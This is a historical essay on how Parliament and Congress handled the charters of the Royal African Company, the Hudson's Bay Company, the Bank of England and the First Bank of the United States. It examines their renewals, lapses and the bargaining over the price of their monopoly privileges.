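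On the northern part of the coast, between Cape Blanco and Cape Mount, the act added a second duty of 10% on most goods that traders brought back, but not on enslaved people. The rate was 5% for redwood, which English clothmakers used as a dye. Further south and east, where Horrigan says traders bought most of their captives, there was no duty on return cargoes. A merchant who took £1,000 of cloth to the Gold Coast therefore paid £100 in total, however many people he carried to Jamaica, while one who took the same cloth to the Gambia and came home with £1,000 of ivory paid £200.

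The arrangement was to last thirteen years and then until the end of the next session of Parliament, "and no longer". Parliament did not have to give notice or repay a loan to end it.

Historians disagree about whether the 1698 act helped or hurt the Royal African Company. Horrigan reports that K. G. Davies, who wrote the standard history of the company, saw the act as a grave defeat, while Pettigrew calls it a remarkable victory because Parliament recognised an unpopular royal company at all. Pettigrew's view makes sense for 1698, but the company's gain depended on the duty covering the cost of the forts, which it did not. Horrigan, citing Davies, says the duty raised £53,741 when the forts needed an estimated £273,172. Many merchants avoided registering their cargoes.

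The company's opponents disputed its bookkeeping. According to its title, the Board of Trade's *Extract out of the report of the Lords Commissioners of Trade*, a sheet printed in 1713, sets out the company's "fictitious and real accounts" of the duty. The forts may therefore have cost less than the company claimed, but the duty would have covered them only if the estimate was about five times too high.

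### How much the slave trade grew

Opening the slave trade to separate traders expanded it. Between 1698 and 1709 they carried about 75,000 enslaved people to the Americas, while the company carried about 18,000. Horrigan also gives figures of 5,500 people for the fifteen years before 1698 and 15,000 for the fifteen years after. These must be yearly averages, since the separate traders alone carried far more than 15,000 in eleven years. If so, the trade nearly tripled.

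Other sources give a larger increase. Pettigrew puts it at 300%, and a 1709 campaign sheet, *An Account of the number of Negroes delivered in to the islands*, reported that the trade was four times as large as it had been under the monopoly. The sheet's figures came from colonial governors, but it was meant to show that open trade worked.

Planters' demand for more enslaved workers also contributed to the growth, and interlopers were already busy before the act passed. But separate traders accounted for most of the growth, which continued through a long war that began in 1702. Schools History's *Lifting of the Royal African Company monopoly* quotes Pettigrew's figures for a longer period. English slavers made 37 voyages in 1686, when the monopoly was at its strongest, and 120 in 1730. The company's share of the trade fell from 86% to 1%.

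Planters had campaigned for more captives at lower prices, but those in Virginia, at least, did not get the lower prices. According to a letter reproduced by Documenting the American South, the company usually charged £20 to £30 there for an enslaved adult, while separate traders charged £20 to £35.

### The campaigns over the African trade

Both sides wanted England to trade in slaves and disagreed only about who should do it. The company based its case on its forts. Charles Davenant, an economist who wrote in its support, argued that only a prince, or a body with a prince's authority, could make lasting agreements with West African rulers. He thought such a body needed a large joint stock and exclusive privileges to defend the trade.

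Separate traders replied that the forts did little for them. A 1698 pamphlet noted that the company had no forts between the River Volta and the Cape of Good Hope, a stretch of coast where traders bought a great many of their captives. Another pamphlet estimated that a single new fort on the Gambia would cost £20,000 to build and £6,000 a year to run.

The separate traders also appealed to English liberty. Pettigrew finds that more than a third of the petitions for opening the trade asked for it to be "freed" or claimed a right to freedom of trade. He also finds that no commentator in these debates objected to slave traders demanding the freedom to enslave others.

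The campaign against the Royal African Company had much broader support than the one against the East India Company. Bristol and Liverpool resented London's control of the trade, and colonists in Barbados, Jamaica, Virginia and Maryland wanted more enslaved workers. Manufacturers joined because merchants paid for captives partly with English cloth. According to one pamphlet, which Pettigrew and Van Cleve quote, the East India trade suited a single company because it sent silver abroad and brought back goods that competed with English ones, but the African trade sold English manufactures and so should have as many exporters as possible.

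In practice, separate traders and the company often worked together. Horrigan's study of the company's duty books shows that they shared ships and sometimes cargoes. The company was deep in debt and had stopped trading by 1709. Many separate traders came to accept that the forts were useful but disagreed about who should run them and who should pay.

### Why nobody replaced the act

The most popular compromise was a regulated company, in which each member traded with his own money. In March 1709, Parliament considered a bill to create one, *An act for the better improvement of the trade to Africa*, but did not pass it.

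The Board of Trade, which advised the government on commerce, tried to settle the matter as the deadline approached. In February 1712, it reviewed questions it had sent to both sides a year earlier (British History Online, *Journal, February 1712*). In March, it heard from supporters of a company that anyone could join for £5 (British History Online, *Journal, March 1712*). They pointed out that the Russia Company had once been exclusive too, and that trade with Russia had grown considerably since it opened. In response, the Board ordered a paper setting out each side's offer.

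A deal was possible. A sheet printed that year, *The Royal African-Company, and separate traders, agree*, listed points that both sides wanted Parliament to include in a settlement. But another bill for a regulated company came up in April and drew objections, including *Some further objections humbly offer'd to the consideration of the legislature*. The only measure that passed dealt with the company's debts. Separate traders seem to have opposed that too, judging by the other side's reply, *The separate-traders queries, or rather clamours*.

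The thirteen years ran out in June 1711, and the next parliamentary session ended in the summer of 1712. The company's duty books stop on 12 July.

The law that had opened the trade lapsed, so in theory the Royal African Company's old monopoly might have revived. The courts had never struck down its charter, which still had about 960 years to run. The company argued that the act on its debts had restored its privileges. But it could not lawfully seize ships, and Queen Anne refused to get involved. Competitors kept trading and stopped paying the duty.

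The separate traders therefore had little reason to compromise. If Parliament did nothing, they would lose the act's formal permission to trade, which they no longer needed, and save 10% on their exports. The company would lose its income from the duty and still have to maintain the forts. Pettigrew and Van Cleve note that throughout the campaign the company needed a new law, while its opponents only had to block one. Pettigrew (2007), in *Parliament and the Escalation of the British Slave Trade, 1690-1714*, accordingly attributes the growth of the slave trade to a "legislative vacuum".

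A bill of May 1713 would have declared the African trade free and open. The Royal African Company opposed it in its *Copy of the propositions for settling the trade to Africa*, and the bill did not pass, but by then the separate traders could manage without it.

The company kept its charter and its forts for almost forty more years. Adam Smith recorded that from 1730 Parliament gave the company £10,000 a year because it could no longer afford its garrisons. The *African Company Act* of 1750 set up a regulated company that traders could join for 40 shillings, whose committee managed the forts but could not restrict the trade.

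### The Hudson's Bay Company's charter and licences

Charles II also chartered the Hudson's Bay Company, on 2 May 1670. He gave it a monopoly on trade in the region around Hudson Bay and ownership of the land, which became known as Rupert's Land. The company took this to mean all the land whose rivers flow into the bay, more than a third of present-day Canada. The Cree and other peoples who lived there had no part in the grant. The charter had no end date, and the only rent was two elks and two black beavers, due whenever the monarch visited.

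Parliament confirmed the Hudson's Bay Company's charter in 1690 for only seven years. It did not renew the confirmation, and the company carried on under the royal charter alone. Unlike the Royal African Company, it owned land and had few English competitors, so it could do without Parliament's support for longer.

The licence of 1821 covered trade outside Rupert's Land. For decades the Hudson's Bay Company had competed with the North West Company of Montreal, whose traders worked inside Rupert's Land and far beyond it. The rivalry turned violent, and both companies used large amounts of alcohol to win the trade of Indigenous hunters. The companies merged in 1821, with the government's encouragement. Parliament then allowed the Crown to license exclusive trade with Indigenous peoples outside Rupert's Land and the existing colonies, for up to twenty-one years at a time.

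The Crown issued the licence that December. The licence granted no land and required the company to keep a register of its employees, help bring people accused of serious crimes to trial and restrict the sale of alcohol to Indigenous people.

The licence would have run until December 1842, but the company applied for a new one in 1837. Its governor, John Pelly, argued that it had restored order and was holding back American and Russian competitors on the Pacific coast. On 30 May 1838 the company gave up the old licence and received another for twenty-one years, at a rent of five shillings a year after the first four years. Renewing early extended its monopoly by about sixteen and a half years, but the Crown kept the right to set up colonies in the licensed territory and exclude the monopoly from them.

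| | Charter of 1670 | Licence of 1821, renewed in 1838 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Rupert's Land | Mainly the far north-west and the land west of the Rocky Mountains |
| Rights | Ownership of the land, government and sole trade | Sole trade with Indigenous peoples |
| Term | Perpetual | 21 years from each grant |
| How it ended | The company surrendered its land and governing powers in 1869–70 | It expired on 30 May 1859 |
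| What the company received | £300,000 and a share of the land | Nothing |

### The select committee of 1857

In February 1857, with just over two years of the licence left, the colonial secretary, Henry Labouchere, asked the Commons to set up a select committee on the Hudson's Bay Company. By then farmers in Canada, which covered only what are now southern Ontario and Quebec, were running short of good land, and Canadian politicians had begun to look west.

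The committee wanted to know whether settlers could farm the company's territory. George Simpson, who ran the company's business in North America, said the land was poorly suited to farming. Members then confronted him with his own travel book, which had praised the soil in some of the same places. His evidence on this point was weak, and he had an obvious motive to discourage farming, since farms would drive away the animals that supplied the fur trade.

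William Draper, a senior Canadian judge, came to London to present Canada's case. Canada argued that France had held much of the interior before the British conquest, so the charter of 1670 could not have granted that land. Draper wanted the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the colonies, to settle the boundary. The government's lawyers advised that it would be unjust to challenge the whole charter after the Crown had accepted it for so long, but that a court could decide how much territory it covered.

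The committee reported in July and recommended that Canada be able to take over the districts best suited to settlement, on the Red and Saskatchewan rivers, once it was ready to govern them. It thought the company should keep its exclusive trade elsewhere, because it feared that competition would bring disorder, flood Indigenous communities with alcohol and wipe out the fur-bearing animals.

These fears had some basis in what happened before 1821, but they were also convenient for the company. One committee member, Edward Ellice, was a major shareholder who had helped arrange the merger. The same evidence could have supported strict rules on alcohol and hunting for every trader.

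### The licence expires

Early in 1858 Labouchere offered to renew the licence for another twenty-one years if the company gave up land as settlers needed it. The company was willing to accept, but the government fell in February before the two sides completed the agreement.

The next government was less accommodating. Edward Bulwer-Lytton, who became colonial secretary that summer, wanted a court to rule on the charter first. The company would not help to test its own title in court, and Canada declined to bring the case. Bulwer-Lytton then offered a short extension to allow more time for a settlement, but the company turned it down, and the licence expired on 30 May 1859.

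By then the monopoly was worth much less. After miners found gold on the Fraser River, Britain created the colony of British Columbia in August 1858, and the Crown cancelled the monopoly there, using a power it had kept in 1838. In the remaining territory a competitor could now trade legally, but would have had to build posts, hire boats and offer credit to hunters who already dealt with the company. In August 1859 Parliament passed an act to provide magistrates there and control the sale of alcohol, which met part of the committee's concern without a monopoly.

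The charter's trading monopoly had also weakened. In 1849 a court at the Red River settlement convicted Guillaume Sayer, a trader of mixed Indigenous and French descent, of dealing in furs illegally. With an armed crowd outside, the court did not punish him, and the company could no longer enforce its monopoly in the settlement. The company's ownership of the land lasted longer and was eventually more valuable.

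### The surrender of Rupert's Land

In 1863 a group of investors bought the Hudson's Bay Company for £1.5 million and resold its shares at a total value of £2 million, largely on the prospect of selling land to settlers. Canada wanted the same land and still disputed the company's title to it, but a court case would have been slow, and the British government preferred a negotiated price. In March 1869 the colonial secretary, Lord Granville, presented terms to both sides and pressed them to accept.

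The company signed the deed of surrender on 19 November 1869. Under the agreement:

- Canada paid the company £300,000.
- The company kept its trading posts and about 45,000 acres around them.
- For fifty years it could claim one-twentieth of the land in each new township in the fertile belt, the farming country between Lake Winnipeg and the Rocky Mountains.
- It could go on trading without paying any special tax.

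The cash came to only 15% of the £2 million share value, or £3 for each £20 share. The land was worth more, and the company eventually received about seven million acres. It also no longer had to pay for governing.

Nobody had consulted the people who lived there. At Red River the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, formed their own government under Louis Riel and forced Canada to negotiate. Canada held back the £300,000 until the following spring, and the transfer took effect on 15 July 1870. The transfer agreement made Canada responsible for settling any claims by Indigenous peoples to compensation for their land.

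### What each company had left

Forts explain much of the difference between the two companies. The Hudson's Bay Company bought its furs at its posts, so it had a reason to keep them with or without a licence. Many of the African company's competitors could buy captives far from its forts, so they did not share the large expense of keeping them, and the company needed either a monopoly or a subsidy to pay for them. This is why the Hudson's Bay Company could refuse a short extension in 1859, while the African company was still petitioning for a settlement in 1712.

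The charters also gave the companies different things to sell. The Hudson's Bay Company's claim to Rupert's Land kept its value, even though Canada had challenged it for more than a decade, because Canada could not settle the land with a secure title until it had either defeated the company in court or paid it. The Royal African Company's thousand-year privilege had become worthless because no court or monarch would enforce it, and after 1712 a merchant needed nothing from the company to trade in Africa.

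## The Bank of England, 1694 to 1844

Parliament could have closed the Bank of England on several dates by giving notice and repaying the Bank's loans, but it never did. It renewed the Bank's charter nine times between 1694 and 1844, usually in return for cheap credit. After the last renewal, the Bank kept its privileges without another bargain.

### The founding loan

William III needed money in 1694 for his war with France, and lenders had reason to distrust the crown. In 1672 Charles II had kept money that London goldsmiths deposited with the Treasury, and he never repaid it. According to *A Private Central Bank* (Santoni, 1984), one of William's long-term loans just before the Bank's foundation paid 14%. The Bank's subscribers lent £1.2 million at 8%, taking up the whole loan within twelve days.

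The subscribers received £100,000 a year, £96,000 in interest and £4,000 for managing the loan. The founding act, which British History Online reproduces, funded this with duties on shipping and drink. Five-sevenths of each weekly payment from a £140,000 annual fund went to the subscribers, and the Treasury had to make up any shortfall from other revenue.

The subscribers also became a corporation that could issue notes, lend money and deal in bills of exchange. It could not trade in goods, because Parliament feared it would corner markets. If it borrowed more than £1.2 million without Parliament's approval, the shareholders were personally liable for the excess.

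Santoni treats the cheap loan as a rent that the Bank paid for its right to issue money:

yearly rent = (market interest rate − rate the government paid) × size of the loan

For 1694 this gives (14% − 8%) × £1.2 million, or £72,000 a year. The true figure was lower if the 14% loan paid interest only until the lender died, as many loans then did, because the Bank's interest had no end date.

Parliament's right to repay the loan and dissolve the Bank, on a year's notice after the option date of 1 August 1705, helped the government as interest rates fell, because it could threaten to replace an 8% loan with cheaper borrowing. It did not need to carry out the threat. The Bank lent another £400,000 without interest in 1708 and £1.6 million in 1742, so the government's annual interest on these loans never rose:

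£1.2 million × 8% = £1.6 million × 6% = £3.2 million × 3% = £96,000

### The nine renewals

The table's list of charters comes from Broz and Grossman, and its annual payments for 1833 and 1844 come from Capie and Anson (2025), *The Issue Department of the Bank of England*.

| Renewal | Years left on the old term | What the Bank gave | What happened to its privileges | New option date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
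| 1697 | 8 | Shares worth £1 million, mostly in exchange for depreciated government debt | No other bank by act of Parliament; Bank stock free of tax | 1710 |
| 1708 | 1 | £400,000 lent without interest | No other bank with more than six partners | 1732 |
| 1713 | 19 | Circulation of £1.2 million in government bills, for a fee | Extended | 1742 |
| 1742 | 0 | £1.6 million lent without interest | Extended | 1764 |
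| 1764 | 0 | £110,000 outright; £1 million lent for two years at 3% | Extended | 1786 |
| 1781 | 5 | £2 million lent for three years at 3% | Extended | 1812 |
| 1800 | 12 | £3 million lent for six years without interest | Extended | 1833 |
| 1833 | 0 | £120,000 a year | Notes became legal tender; other joint-stock banks could take deposits in London | 1844 or 1855 |
| 1844 | 0 (Broz and Grossman: 11) | £180,000 a year, including £60,000 in place of stamp duty | Control of any growth in banknotes | 1855 |

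Broz and Grossman count eleven years left on the charter in 1844 because the charter of 1833 ran until 1855. But in 1833 the government had proposed a right to give notice after ten years, and *The Paper Currency of England Dispassionately Considered*, a pamphlet of January 1856, confirms that the act of 1833 included one. If the ten years ran from 1 August 1834, as both sides had assumed in their letters, the government could first give notice on 1 August 1844. The new act became law on 19 July, less than two weeks earlier.

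The Bank won its most valuable privileges in its first two renewals, after discovering how little its original charter protected it. In 1696 Parliament approved a rival, the National Land Bank, but its promoters could not raise the loan they had promised the government, and it never opened. The Bank still wanted protection from future rivals, and in 1697 Parliament promised that no other bank would be "erected or established" by act of Parliament while the Bank existed.

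In return, the Bank helped the government by issuing new shares in exchange for tallies, wooden sticks that recorded government debts. Tallies were then selling for 40% below face value, but the Bank accepted them at full face value as payment for four-fifths of each share. Subscribers paid the remaining fifth in the Bank's own notes or bills. The Bank took in about £800,000 of government debt that would have sold for £480,000 in the market, and the government agreed to pay it 8% interest on the full amount.

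The promise of 1697 left private partnerships free to set up banks without an act of Parliament. In 1708 Parliament closed most of this gap by forbidding groups of more than six people in England to borrow on notes payable on demand or within six months. This kept competitors small, because banks then raised most of their money by issuing notes. The rule did not mention deposits, an omission that mattered more than a century later.

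Ending the charter also became more expensive as the Bank helped the government to borrow more. From 1697 Parliament had to repay the other government debts the Bank held as well as the original loan. The preamble to the *Bank of England Act 1708* (vLex) records a further condition from the previous year or so, that the Bank would remain a corporation until the government had redeemed a new issue of Exchequer bills, which were short-term government debts.

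### A contract meant to change

Economists had often explained the Bank as a way for Parliament to convince lenders that it would repay them. Broz and Grossman object that this treats the Bank as permanent, when Parliament could have closed it. They describe the charter as an incomplete contract, meaning one that cannot specify what each side must do in every future event. The government and the Bank therefore planned to revise it as they learned what the government needed and what the monopoly earned. If the Bank's profits were higher than expected, for example, ministers could ask for a larger share.

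In each renegotiation, the threat was that the Bank would be dissolved, which would have hurt both sides. The government would have had to repay the Bank and would have lost a useful lender. Investors in a replacement might also have demanded a higher return after seeing the first bank dissolved.

The threat of dissolution cannot explain every renewal. When the government renewed the Bank's charter in 1713, it could not dissolve the Bank for another nineteen years, and when it did so again in 1800, for another twelve. Ministers had little to threaten the Bank with, short of breaking Parliament's promise, so they sold it extra years of privilege. These early renewals still fit the idea of a contract that both sides adjusted to events, but they looked more like sales than reviews of the Bank's performance.

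### What the statistics show

If Broz and Grossman are right, renewals should have come when the government was short of money or when the monopoly had become more valuable. They tested this with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something lasts before an event, in this case Parliament replacing one charter with another. The hazard is the chance that a charter still in force is replaced in a given year. Nine renewals in 151 years give an average hazard of about 6% a year.

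In its simplest version, the model is

hazard = baseline × 0.934ˢ

The baseline hazard depends on how long the current charter has lasted. The government's surplus, s, is revenue minus spending, as a percentage of revenue plus spending, and is negative when there is a deficit. Each extra point of surplus lowers the hazard by 6.6% (a hazard ratio of 0.934), and each extra point of deficit raises it by about 7.1% (1 ÷ 0.934 ≈ 1.071).

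Broz and Grossman use war to illustrate the size of the effect. Britain was at war in 70 of the 151 years. The average balance was −16.814% in war years and −6.578% over the whole period, a difference of 10.236 points. They calculate:

0.934^10.236 = 0.497

Their figure of 0.497 means that an average year had about half the hazard of a war year, so renewal was about twice as likely in a war year (1 ÷ 0.497 ≈ 2.01). They understate this result when they conclude that war made renewal 50% more likely.

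The average across all years includes the war years. For the 81 years of peace alone, the same figures imply an average surplus of about 2.3%, 19.1 points above the war average. Under the model, that difference makes renewal about 3.7 times as likely in war as in peace.

Counting the renewals directly gives a smaller difference. Six of the nine came in war years. That is 8.6 renewals per hundred years of war and 3.7 per hundred years of peace, so the rate was about 2.3 times as high in war. But if the nine renewals had fallen at random, six or more would have landed in war years about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that war mattered.

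The model's result is statistically stronger, since chance alone would produce so large an effect only about 1% of the time. The model also uses the size of each year's deficit, which is more informative than whether there was a war. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain, because nine renewals are very few for a model of this kind and small changes in method change the estimate a lot. When Broz and Grossman add the change in the Bank's share price over the previous two years, the hazard ratio for the surplus falls from 0.934 to 0.756. With that figure, the first war calculation makes renewal more than seventeen times as likely in a war year as in an average year, for a given change in the share price.

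The model also leaves out the option date, when the government could give notice to end the charter. It includes the time since the last renewal, but that is a poor guide to how soon the government could end the charter, because the guaranteed terms ranged from eleven to thirty-three years. Parliament renewed the charter in 1708, 1742, 1764, 1833 and 1844 at or close to an option date, so the government and the Bank would have held talks around those times even if the budget had balanced.

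Broz and Grossman partly address this by comparing early renewals with late ones. Deficits grew before both, but much more before renewals that came over ten years early. They list three renewals in this early group, those of 1713, 1800 and 1844. Without 1844, the comparison relies on two renewals that both followed years of expensive war.

#### The share price

For a given budget balance, a 1% rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year increased the hazard of renewal by about 13%. Broz and Grossman take this as a sign that ministers reopened the bargain when they saw the monopoly becoming more profitable. Members of Parliament did discuss the Bank's share price and dividends in this way. But investors may also have raised the price by buying shares because they expected a renewal.

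Broz and Grossman also find that, on average, the share price fell somewhat before renewals and rose afterwards. The fall seems to contradict the model's result. Both can be true if large deficits were lowering the price before renewals, because the model separates the deficit's effect from other changes in the price. The rise after a renewal is easier to interpret, as shareholders had just gained more years of guaranteed privilege.

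#### The renewal of 1833

The model does not predict the 1833 renewal. Broz and Grossman suggest that by then the government no longer depended on the Bank for loans, and that Parliament was more concerned with how the Bank managed the currency. In 1721 the Bank, the East India Company and the South Sea Company held £32.8 million of the government's £62 million of long-term debt. After the mid-eighteenth century, the government increasingly borrowed from the public instead.

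That explains why the bargain changed. It changed when it did simply because the option date came in 1833, and the two sides had to decide what would happen next. Hansard records Sir Henry Parnell asking ministers for their plans as early as December 1830, because the charter would "expire in 1833".

### Savile's question in 1781

In June 1781, five years before the option date, the prime minister, Lord North, asked Parliament to extend the Bank's privileges to 1812. The Bank would lend £2 million, the sum North had failed to get from the East India Company, at 3%. He planned to use the loan to pay off expensive navy debt from the American war. He hoped this would raise the price of the remaining navy bills and make it cheaper for the navy to borrow. He estimated the public's total gain at £300,000 to £500,000.

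Sir George Savile, a member for Yorkshire, said that the public had an estate to sell and that the House should be discussing "the worth of the estate" instead. By his calculation, North was selling privileges worth several million pounds for £150,000. Savile also wanted to wait, because the old charter had five years to run and he expected the government to get better terms in peacetime.

Savile's figure of £150,000 equals a saving of 2.5 percentage points of interest on £2 million for three years, so he was probably comparing the Bank's 3% with a market rate of about 5.5%. North's higher estimate may have included the benefit of higher prices for navy bills.

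To see what these prices implied, suppose that money earned 5% a year. The Bank was buying twenty-six extra years of privilege, which would begin five years later. In 1781, a privilege that yielded £1 a year over that period was worth:

((1 − 1.05⁻²⁶) ÷ 0.05) × 1.05⁻⁵ ≈ £11.26

A price of £150,000 was therefore fair if the privileges were worth about £13,300 a year to the Bank. North's highest figure, £500,000, was fair if they were worth about £44,400 a year. If Savile's "several millions" meant £3 million, the privileges would have had to be worth about £266,000 a year for that price to be fair.

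Savile and several others attributed all of the Bank's profit to its charter. North and the Bank's governor, Ewer, replied that some came from the Bank's reputation, its large capital and the work of its directors. Their objection was reasonable, because a bank without a monopoly could also make money. But as Broz and Grossman note, the Bank owed part of its reputation and capital to the charter.

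Lord North urgently needed money and had no competing offer against which to judge the Bank's. By contrast, when the East India Company bargained with Parliament in 1730, rival merchants had shown what someone else would pay. Andrew Jackson later raised North's problem, how to value a charter, over an American bank.

The Commons approved the renewal by 109 votes to 30. The next renewal suggests that Savile's argument about the price had merit. In 1800 the Bank lent the government £3 million without interest for six years, in return for extending its charter from 1812 to 1833. At a market rate of 5.5%, the loan saved the government £990,000 in interest, more than six times Savile's figure for 1781, for an extension of only twenty-one years. The comparison is rough, because the Bank had grown and another war had made money scarce. William Pitt, the prime minister, told the Commons that he had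 drafted the 1800 proposal himself and then submitted it to the Bank.

### Critics wait for the option date

In 1797, during the wars with France, the government told the Bank to stop exchanging its notes for gold, and the Bank did not fully resume until 1821. Capie and Anson report that the Bank issued many more notes in these years and that its profits rose sharply.

David Ricardo, an economist and member of Parliament, argued that the profits from issuing notes belonged to the public. In a plan published in 1824, after his death, he proposed transferring the power to issue notes from the Bank to a separate public body. The Bank could have remained a corporation and continued its ordinary banking business.

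Other critics objected to what the government paid the Bank for managing its debt. Hansard reports that in a Commons debate in February 1824, one member said £160,000 a year would be generous, compared with the existing charge of about £260,000. The Bank answered that a cut would be a breach of faith, because its charter and an act of 1808 entitled it to the money. According to Hansard, even Pascoe Grenfell, a persistent critic, had assured the Commons in 1815 that he did not want to interfere with any existing contract. The guarantee therefore delayed the argument until 1833.

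Parliament narrowed the monopoly before then, after a banking crisis in 1825. Many people blamed the crisis partly on the weakness of banks outside London, which the six-partner rule had kept small. In 1826, with the Bank's reluctant consent, Parliament allowed larger joint-stock banks more than 65 miles from London. The government needed the Bank's loans less by then, which probably made it more willing to ask for the change.

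### The bargain of 1833

Lord Althorp, the Chancellor, and the Bank set out their terms in letters, which appear in Goulburn's *A Copy of the Correspondence between the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Bank of England* (1833). Althorp's first offer was tough, but he soon gave up most of his demands.

| | Althorp, 1 April | The Bank, 15 April | Althorp, 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 10 years | 21 years | 21 years, with a break after 10 |
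| Area around London closed to other joint-stock banks that issued notes | 25 miles | 65 miles | 65 miles |
| Repayment of the £14.5 million debt | £7.5 million | A quarter | A quarter |
| Yearly payment the Bank would give up | £248,000 | £100,000 | £120,000 |
| Published accounts | Weekly, three months late | Quarterly, if the government insisted | Quarterly |

The directors said they could not recommend the first offer to their shareholders, because the Bank would manage the public debt for nothing. They called twenty-one years "the usual period" for a charter and warned that frequent interference with the currency would harm the country. After a long parliamentary inquiry, they also accepted that only the public good could justify a renewal.

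They offered to consider a fair calculation of the price the government could get from a new bank of the same kind. This was close to the valuation Savile had wanted, but neither side seems to have made it. The final £120,000 was much nearer to the Bank's £100,000 than to the £248,000 Althorp had first demanded, and it was close to the £100,000 saving the Bank's critics had wanted nine years earlier.

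Althorp made concessions even though the government no longer urgently needed a loan and was offering to repay one. But the Bank held the gold that other banks relied on in a crisis, and closing it would have disrupted the whole system. The break after ten years gave Althorp some protection if the arrangement worked badly.

The resulting act made the Bank's notes legal tender from 1 August 1834, according to the section reproduced in the World Gold Council's *Bank of England Act, 1833*. Creditors then had to accept the notes in payment, except from the Bank itself. Althorp had also proposed exempting short-term bills from the usury laws, which capped interest rates, and had given this as one reason for asking the Bank to pay more. Hansard reports that one member argued in the Commons that the Bank could therefore fairly object if Parliament dropped the exemption.

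Parliament also made clear that other joint-stock banks could open in and around London to take deposits, as long as they did not issue notes. The 1708 rule had restricted only borrowing on notes and short-term bills, and deposit banking had since become a practical alternative. The Bank kept its monopoly of joint-stock note issue around London, but it now faced large competitors for deposits there.

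### The Bank Charter Act of 1844

As the break date approached, the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, asked his cabinet to choose between leaving everything as it was, creating the independent note-issuing body that Ricardo had proposed, and dividing the Bank into two departments (Goodhart 2018, *The Bank of England, 1694-2017*). The cabinet almost unanimously chose to divide the Bank. Peel had already discussed this plan with the Bank's governor and deputy governor, and it avoided the disruption of building a new institution.

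One department would issue notes and the other would carry on ordinary banking. The Bank could issue £14 million in notes backed by government debt and other securities, but had to hold gold or silver against any notes beyond that. Existing banks could keep issuing notes within limits, but no new bank could start issuing them. When an existing bank stopped, the Bank could take over part of its issue.

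The act barely changed the fixed price of the Bank's privileges. Before it, the Bank gave up £120,000 a year and paid about £63,000 in stamp duty on its notes, about £183,000 in total. Afterwards it paid £180,000 a year. But the government gained the profits from any later increase in the £14 million limit. This dealt with part of the uncertainty that Broz and Grossman describe, because the public's share could now rise without a new bargain.

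Section 27 of the *Bank Charter Act 1844* still allowed the Bank's exclusive privileges to be ended on twelve months' notice after 1 August 1855. The government would have to repay £11,015,100 and its other debts to the Bank, and pay any arrears of the £100,000 a year that Parliament had granted in 1694.

The founding act had said that the corporation would cease after notice and repayment. The 1844 clause allowed a government to end only the exclusive privileges, which would have opened note issue to competition without closing the Bank.

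### Why no further renewal followed

The Bank received no new charter in August 1855 and did not need to ask for one, because its privileges continued until the government gave notice. Ministers would have had to raise £11 million during a war with Russia to end an arrangement that Parliament had redesigned only eleven years earlier.

In 1694 the government was paying the Bank 8% interest on its debt, and falling interest rates later made repayment attractive. By 1833 it was paying about 3%, roughly what it would have paid other lenders, so it had little to gain by borrowing a large sum to repay the Bank.

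The government could also change the arrangement without renewing the charter. The 1844 act let the limit on notes backed by securities rise as other banks stopped issuing their own, and it rose ten times between 1855 and 1914, reaching £18.45 million. In financial panics the government let the Bank exceed the limit. An act of 1892 (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book) cut the interest on the government's £11,015,100 debt to the Bank to 2.75%, and to 2.5% from 1903, though the Bank could refuse the second cut.

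From 1928 the Treasury took all the profits from issuing banknotes, as Ricardo had wanted. The government bought the Bank from its shareholders in 1946. In July 1994, for the Bank's three-hundredth anniversary, the government repaid its old debt to the Bank, including the original £1.2 million.

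## The two Banks of the United States, 1791 to 1836

Congress twice chartered a national bank for twenty years, and both charters ran out. In 1811 the House rejected renewal of the First Bank's charter by one vote, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate against it. In 1832 both houses voted to renew the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill and its supporters could not override the veto.

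### The First Bank's charter

Alexander Hamilton, the first secretary of the Treasury, modeled the national bank he proposed in December 1790 on the Bank of England. *The First Bank of the United States*, by the economic historian David Cowen, sets out the terms. The charter would last twenty years, during which Congress would not create another national bank. Private investors would put up $8 million and the government $2 million. The bank could issue up to $10 million in notes, which the government would accept for taxes, an advantage over the notes of other banks. In return, the government would have a ready lender and somewhere to keep its money.

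James Madison, then a member of the House, thought twenty years was too long for an untried institution in a young country, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The First Bank of the United States*. He and Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, also argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank. The House passed the bill 39 to 20. The National Park Service's *Establishing the First Bank* notes that 33 supporters came from the North, while almost all the opponents came from the South. Hamilton persuaded President Washington that Congress had implied powers as well as those the Constitution listed, and Washington signed the bill on 25 February 1791.

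By the end of 1795 the bank had lent the government more than $6 million, or 60% of the bank's capital. This was more than it could comfortably afford, and the directors asked for some of the money back. The Treasury raised it by selling shares it held in the bank between 1796 and 1802, which also reduced what the government stood to lose if the bank closed.

Congress did not have to give notice or repay a loan to end this charter. It only had to do nothing until March 1811.

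### How the charter lapsed in 1811

The shareholders asked for a renewal in the spring of 1808, three years before the charter expired. The Senate referred the request to Albert Gallatin, the Treasury secretary, who favoured the bank but took almost a year to reply. The Philadelphia Fed explains that he was waiting for President Jefferson, who still opposed the bank, to leave office. In March 1809 Gallatin recommended renewing the charter and tripling the bank's capital to $30 million.

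Madison, the new president, now supported the bank too, because he thought years of practice had settled the constitutional question. But the bill stalled in the House in April 1810, and the shareholders had to apply again on 10 December, less than three months before the charter ended.

The House rejected renewal by 65 votes to 64 on 24 January 1811. On 20 February the Senate tied 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton, an enemy of Madison and Gallatin, cast the deciding vote against the bank. The ABA Banking Journal reports that both votes were on preliminary motions, and that the bank's supporters did not think the House vote had ended its chances. The bank closed on 3 March.

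The form of the charter mattered a great deal with margins this small. If the charter had continued until Congress gave notice, as the Bank of England's did, opponents would have needed to pass a law to end it. Madison could have vetoed that law, and the opponents were far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

#### Why the bank lost

Many opponents said the bank was unconstitutional. Henry Clay of Kentucky voted against it in 1811 partly for this reason, but later tried to show that few senators had shared the objection. The Senate had split 17 to 17 on renewal. In *Henry Clay's Speech on Jackson's Bank Veto*, he said that one of the 17 opponents had told him he never doubted Congress's power to create a bank, and that three others voted for a national bank in 1815. Clay therefore counted a majority of 21 to 13 for the bank's constitutionality.

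Clay was defending the Second Bank when he made this calculation, and part of it is weak. The three senators who supported a bank in 1815 may have had constitutional doubts in 1811 and then changed their minds, as Clay did.

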